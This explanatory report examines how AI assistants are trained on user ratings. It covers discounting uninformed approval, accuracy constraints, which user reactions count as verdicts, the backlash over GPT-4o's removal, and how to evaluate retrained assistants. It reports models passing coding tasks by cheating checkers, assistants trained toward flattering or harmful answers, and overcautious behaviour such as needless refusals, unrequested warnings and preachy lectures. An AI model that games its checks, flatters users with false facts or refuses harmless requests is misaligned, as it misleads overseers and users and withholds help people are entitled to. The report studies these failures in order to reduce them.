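A slight discount helped and a large one hurt, perhaps because rejected work still contains a lot of usable code. Half weight doing worse than none is hard to explain, so some of these differences may be noise. The Qwen Team conclude that reweighting changes how strongly a model learns from an example but not the direction in which it learns. Their better method, which explicitly pushed the model away from rejected work, scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation.

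These engineers could often see whether the code worked, so the experiment is mainly about using sound verdicts well. Its labeling method also applies to misleading verdicts, because the labels recorded what the user felt separately from whether the verdict was fair. For example, a user might reject work that followed their instructions exactly. A developer who corrects ratings should likewise store the original with the correction, so that they can undo a mistaken correction.

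### When the better-informed choice wins

Suppose people often ask an assistant how to lose weight before a wedding. Answer A recommends a five-day juice fast. It gets 80% approval at first, but only 35% from users who know that most of the lost weight is water and will come back. Answer B recommends a slower plan and gets 60% at first and 70% from informed users. With weight $w$ on informed approval, the scores are

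$$R_A=0.80(1-w)+0.35w,\qquad R_B=0.60(1-w)+0.70w$$

B scores higher when $0.55w>0.20$, so $w$ has to exceed about 0.36. In general, if A leads by $g$ on immediate approval and B leads by $h$ on informed approval, B wins once $w$ exceeds

$$w^*=\frac{g}{g+h}$$

An error that affects both informed estimates equally does no harm, because $h$ stays the same. Errors in opposite directions matter much more because they change $h$. If informed approval is really 45% for A and 60% for B, then $h$ is 15 points instead of 35 and the threshold rises to 0.57, so a developer who had chosen $w=0.4$ would be training the assistant to recommend the juice fast.

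Sampling error alone can do this. If each estimate is based on 100 informed ratings, the 95% range for $h$ is about 22 to 48 points, and the range for the threshold is 0.29 to 0.48. With 25 ratings each, the threshold could be from 0.25 to 0.69. A weight of 0.5 would therefore be fairly safe with the larger samples but not with the smaller ones. These ranges don't account for bias, such as more careful users being more willing to answer a follow-up question.

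Someone who cared only about informed approval and trusted the estimates completely would set $w=1$. A lower weight makes sense if the estimates are poor, or if people's enjoyment of reading an answer matters in itself.

A narrow win may also change behaviour less than expected. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, and $\beta=0.1$. With $w=0$, the optimal policy favours A by 7.4 to 1. With $w=0.5$, it favours B by only 2.1 to 1, so almost a third of users would still hear about the juice fast. With $w=1$, it favours B by 33 to 1.

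### Weighted sums and minimum standards

In any weighted sum of accuracy and approval, enough approval can make up for a factual error. For example, a fact-checker might give a flat "no visa needed" a 60% chance of being right, while 95% of travellers approve of it. A more careful reply might have a 90% chance of being right and 40% approval. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on approval, the flat answer scores 0.74 and the careful one 0.70.

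The alternative is a constraint, like the minimum standard of helpfulness that Han and colleagues suggested for hearts. The developer sets a minimum accuracy $t$ and lets the ratings decide only among answers that reach it:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y\,:\,a(x,y)\ge t}\; r_{\text{user}}(x,y)$$

Here $a(x,y)$ is the estimated chance that the answer is accurate and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the score learned from ratings. With $t=0.8$, only the careful reply qualifies.

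The accuracy standard has to apply to each answer. If the developer requires only that answers be 90% accurate on average, the best policy again maximises a weighted sum of accuracy and approval, with the same weights for every answer. The assistant could then meet the average by being careful where users are indifferent and giving wrong answers where they are most popular.

Constraints also have drawbacks. An answer with a 79% chance of being right fails while one with 81% passes, although the checker can't measure that finely. If the checker wrongly rejects a true answer, good ratings from experts can't reverse the decision, however many there are. When no candidate passes, the assistant needs a fallback, such as explaining what it couldn't confirm. The bookkeeper's cheerful answer may contain no false sentence, so it would pass a check on each statement. The standard should therefore also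 cover omissions of the facts in $F$. Ratings alone are enough when there is nothing to check, as with a poem about a goldfish.

Models will also learn to exploit any gap in the checker during training. On three sets of coding tasks, the Qwen Team's models at first passed 28.6% of tasks by cheating. Screening the tasks better and monitoring the models' behaviour cut this to 0.6%. The team argue that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve, and fact-checkers probably need the same rebuilding.

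### Which reactions count as verdicts

A thumbs button lets users rate a response directly, but they may not evaluate it in their next message, so developers who infer satisfaction from that message first have to work out whether the user judged the response at all.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with a very small language model that shopped for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The model started at about 13 out of 100 on a shopping exam. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

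In other runs the judge was a second small model that saw only the request and the customer's reaction. One version simply scored each reaction. It gave full marks when a customer thanked the assistant warmly for trying but left with nothing. Three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of the three had learned from one to three of these polite farewells.

The next version of the judge scored a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, silence and moving on without comment had no effect on the model's training. On recorded reactions, this judge misclassified 1.0% of cases of users giving up or politely complaining as success, compared with 15.8% before. It also accepted fewer plain statements of satisfaction, 59% compared with 70%.

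After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, and the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single farewell. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 with the judge that had access to the outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline, since runs that learned from even fewer had held their gains for two weeks.

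Reading reactions correctly didn't help when customers couldn't see the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers had no access to the database the assistant was supposed to change. They thanked the assistant sincerely and the judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations the judge accepted had failed. When a slightly larger model was trained on these conversations, the share of test tasks it completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered that share, to 13%, so misleading thanks may not explain the whole fall.

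No real people took part, and the shopping model learned little except to complete a purchase. With so few lessons a night, a single bad one could dominate the training, which would not happen to a developer with millions of ratings. Even so, Kongsilp sensibly advises trusting a verdict only where the user could check the result, and learning nothing from an unclear verdict.

However, keeping only clear verdicts leaves a sample made up mostly of failures. The Qwen Team classed 76.6% of the engineers' reactions after the opening requests as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. People whose code works tend to move on to the next job. The Qwen Team therefore kept the neutral stretches as ordinary training text, without treating them as praise or blame.

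### When the developer is wrong

All of this assumes that the developer can tell when a user is mistaken. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an AI judge can do this for the developer.

They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained, and had models revise the faulty answer with and without seeing the complaint. A strong model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model the figures were 53% and 26%. They then picked out the cases in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a still stronger model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in just 34% of the strong model's cases and 54% of the small model's. (Some of the others were ties.)

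Those two percentages are uncertain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic decisions about which real problems were fixed. In a parallel test with deliberately planted errors, agreement was good, and the judge chose correctly 55% and 81% of the time. Even so, a developer who discarded every complaint that an AI judge disagreed with would lose many sound corrections. Complaints are also better evidence than approval in one respect, because users who complain have usually noticed something that users who approve may have missed.

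An AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the rest reflected the user's taste or circumstances, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That user isn't misinformed, but her preference should be saved in her own settings rather than used to train the model for everyone.

The broader objection is to paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. A company that can declare approval uninformed can also discount approval it finds inconvenient, embarrassing or in poor taste, and call the result what users really want. Even a sincere company may be wrong about what users want, as critics of the concept of adaptive preferences say outsiders often are.

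### The removal of GPT-4o

Users object strongly to having such things decided for them, as OpenAI found in August 2025. On 7 August it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, at $20 a month according to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*.

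This was a product decision, not a change to how ratings were weighted. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better model and did not say it was removing GPT-4o because people were wrong to like it. But three days earlier, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In an 11 August post quoted by PC Gamer, Altman worried about users who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". This is close to a description of uninformed approval, and the words in brackets let users define their own well-being. He also said in the post that OpenAI would generally treat adults like adults, which would sometimes mean pushing back so that they got "what they really want".

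*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the model's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to argue in terms of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not detectably more likely to express grief. Users seem to have objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to losing the model.

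In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and used a language model to classify 61,846 posts. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
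| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11% |

Few of these reasons look like factual mistakes that a company could correct. Users know better than OpenAI whether they like a model's style. Their claims about emotional support are harder to assess, because a person can sincerely feel supported by a model that is making things worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That may be true of some protesters, but it fits poorly with those who complained about broken work routines. It would also let a company dismiss almost any complaint about a product that people love.

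The protesters were not a fair sample of users either. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and people who had never liked GPT-4o had no reason to post.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the sudden removal of older models a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. His colleague Nick Turley called the lack of a transition an oversight, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*. In late September, though, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. This overrode users' choices more directly than the removal had, because the choice was still on the screen.

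On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since gained more personality and let people choose a tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimates was perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them complained that the newer models had safeguards to discourage the relationships they valued.

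The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of what people wanted. It appears to count everyone who used ChatGPT, including people who would have had to pay to choose GPT-4o, which was no longer the default. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, on 11 March.

The episode shows that a company with more data on its users than anyone else can misjudge what they value, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for them.

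### Informing users before overruling them

Discounting a rating is milder than removing a model. The traveller loses nothing if her thumbs up for "no visa needed" never reaches the reward model, and the main effect is on later travellers, who get a better answer. She has a strong claim to make decisions about her own trip, but a much weaker claim to have her mistake shape what the assistant tells strangers. The objection becomes strong again when the developer discounts a taste that those strangers share, because they then get an assistant none of them would have chosen.

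The most important safeguard is to correct ratings for users' factual misunderstandings without overriding their values. A developer may lower the score of the juice-fast answer because users didn't know about the water, but not because its staff think people shouldn't diet for weddings.

Outsiders can check whether a developer follows its rule for discounting ratings only if the developer discloses it. A useful disclosure would be specific, such as "We ignore approval of tax answers that fail our fact-check. We do not discount ratings of tone." None of the companies in this report has published anything that precise about its current training. Some secrecy is understandable, because people could game a detailed rule, but naming the subjects and kinds of fact it covers would do little to help them.

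Users should also be able to contest a decision to discount their rating, ideally just after they give it, while the developer can still reach them. When the bookkeeper taps thumbs up, she sees a note: "This answer didn't mention the $18,000 bonus in your contract. Do you want to change your rating?" If she keeps her rating, it should count in full as an informed one. If she thinks the note is wrong about her contract, she can say so, and the developer learns about an error in its checker.

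This is better than silently changing her 1 to a 0.46, because she learns the fact while she can still use it. Doing it after every reply would be exhausting, so it makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

Settings can accommodate much of the difference in people's tastes. OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm let someone who misses GPT-4o's manner have more of it without OpenAI training that manner into everyone's assistant. But a setting shouldn't change the facts the assistant gives, so even the warmest version has to mention the bonus.

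### Checking the trained assistant

The developer needs to know whether users are better off, and the first thing to measure is the gap between immediate and later approval. A smaller gap isn't enough by itself. Suppose the old assistant and two retrained versions get these results from randomly assigned users:

| Assistant | Immediate approval | Informed approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
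| New, version 1 | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| New, version 2 | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

Version 2 has the smallest gap because people dislike it from the start. Version 1 is the one to release, since informed approval rose by 16 points while immediate approval fell by six. The informed ratings should come from new users and, where possible, rely on facts and checkers not used in training. Otherwise the assistant may only have learned what the training checkers look for.

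An average can hide harm to a few people. Altman wrote in his August post that most users can tell reality from role-play but a small percentage cannot. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a new version doubles the share of their conversations that go badly, from 5% to 10%. In a test with 10,000 conversations, that adds ten bad ones. The overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, and nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues' simulated assistant, which learned to mistreat such a minority, would pass this test. The developer has to collect extra conversations from the groups at risk, through volunteers, clinicians or simulated users, and report their results separately. Guessing from private chats who is vulnerable would raise its own problems.

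Results for people with few alternatives also need a separate check. An assistant that has learned to send everyone to a professional may look responsible on average while giving the tenant who can't afford a lawyer even less help than its earlier vague answers did. Removing help that people rely on can also hurt them, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in August 2025 about OpenAI's plan to have ChatGPT stop answering questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and help users think them through instead. More careful advice may be wise, but someone who already relied on direct answers would lose them without warning.

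Overcorrection is the opposite failure to flattery. An assistant rewarded for correcting people may disagree for no reason, add unnecessary warnings or answer a plain question with a lecture. To detect this, the developer should test it on true claims as well as false ones. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and the assistant challenges 90% of false claims but also 15% of true ones. Out of 100 claims, it rightly challenges 18 and wrongly challenges 12, so 40% of its objections are mistaken, yet it would score 90% on a test containing only false claims.

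Other signs are easy to count: refusals of harmless requests, warnings per reply, and questions the assistant returns to the user unanswered. In January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still refused requests needlessly and gave "overly cautious or preachy responses". A later update, GPT-5.3 Instant, changed ChatGPT's tone, relevance and flow in response to user feedback, and OpenAI said that such problems don't always show up in benchmarks.

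Few measures detect a preachy or condescending tone better than ordinary immediate ratings. The traveller can't tell whether the answer about her visa is correct, but she knows at once whether the assistant talked down to her. If thumbs-down ratings for preachiness increase after the developer starts discounting ratings, the developer should still give them full weight.
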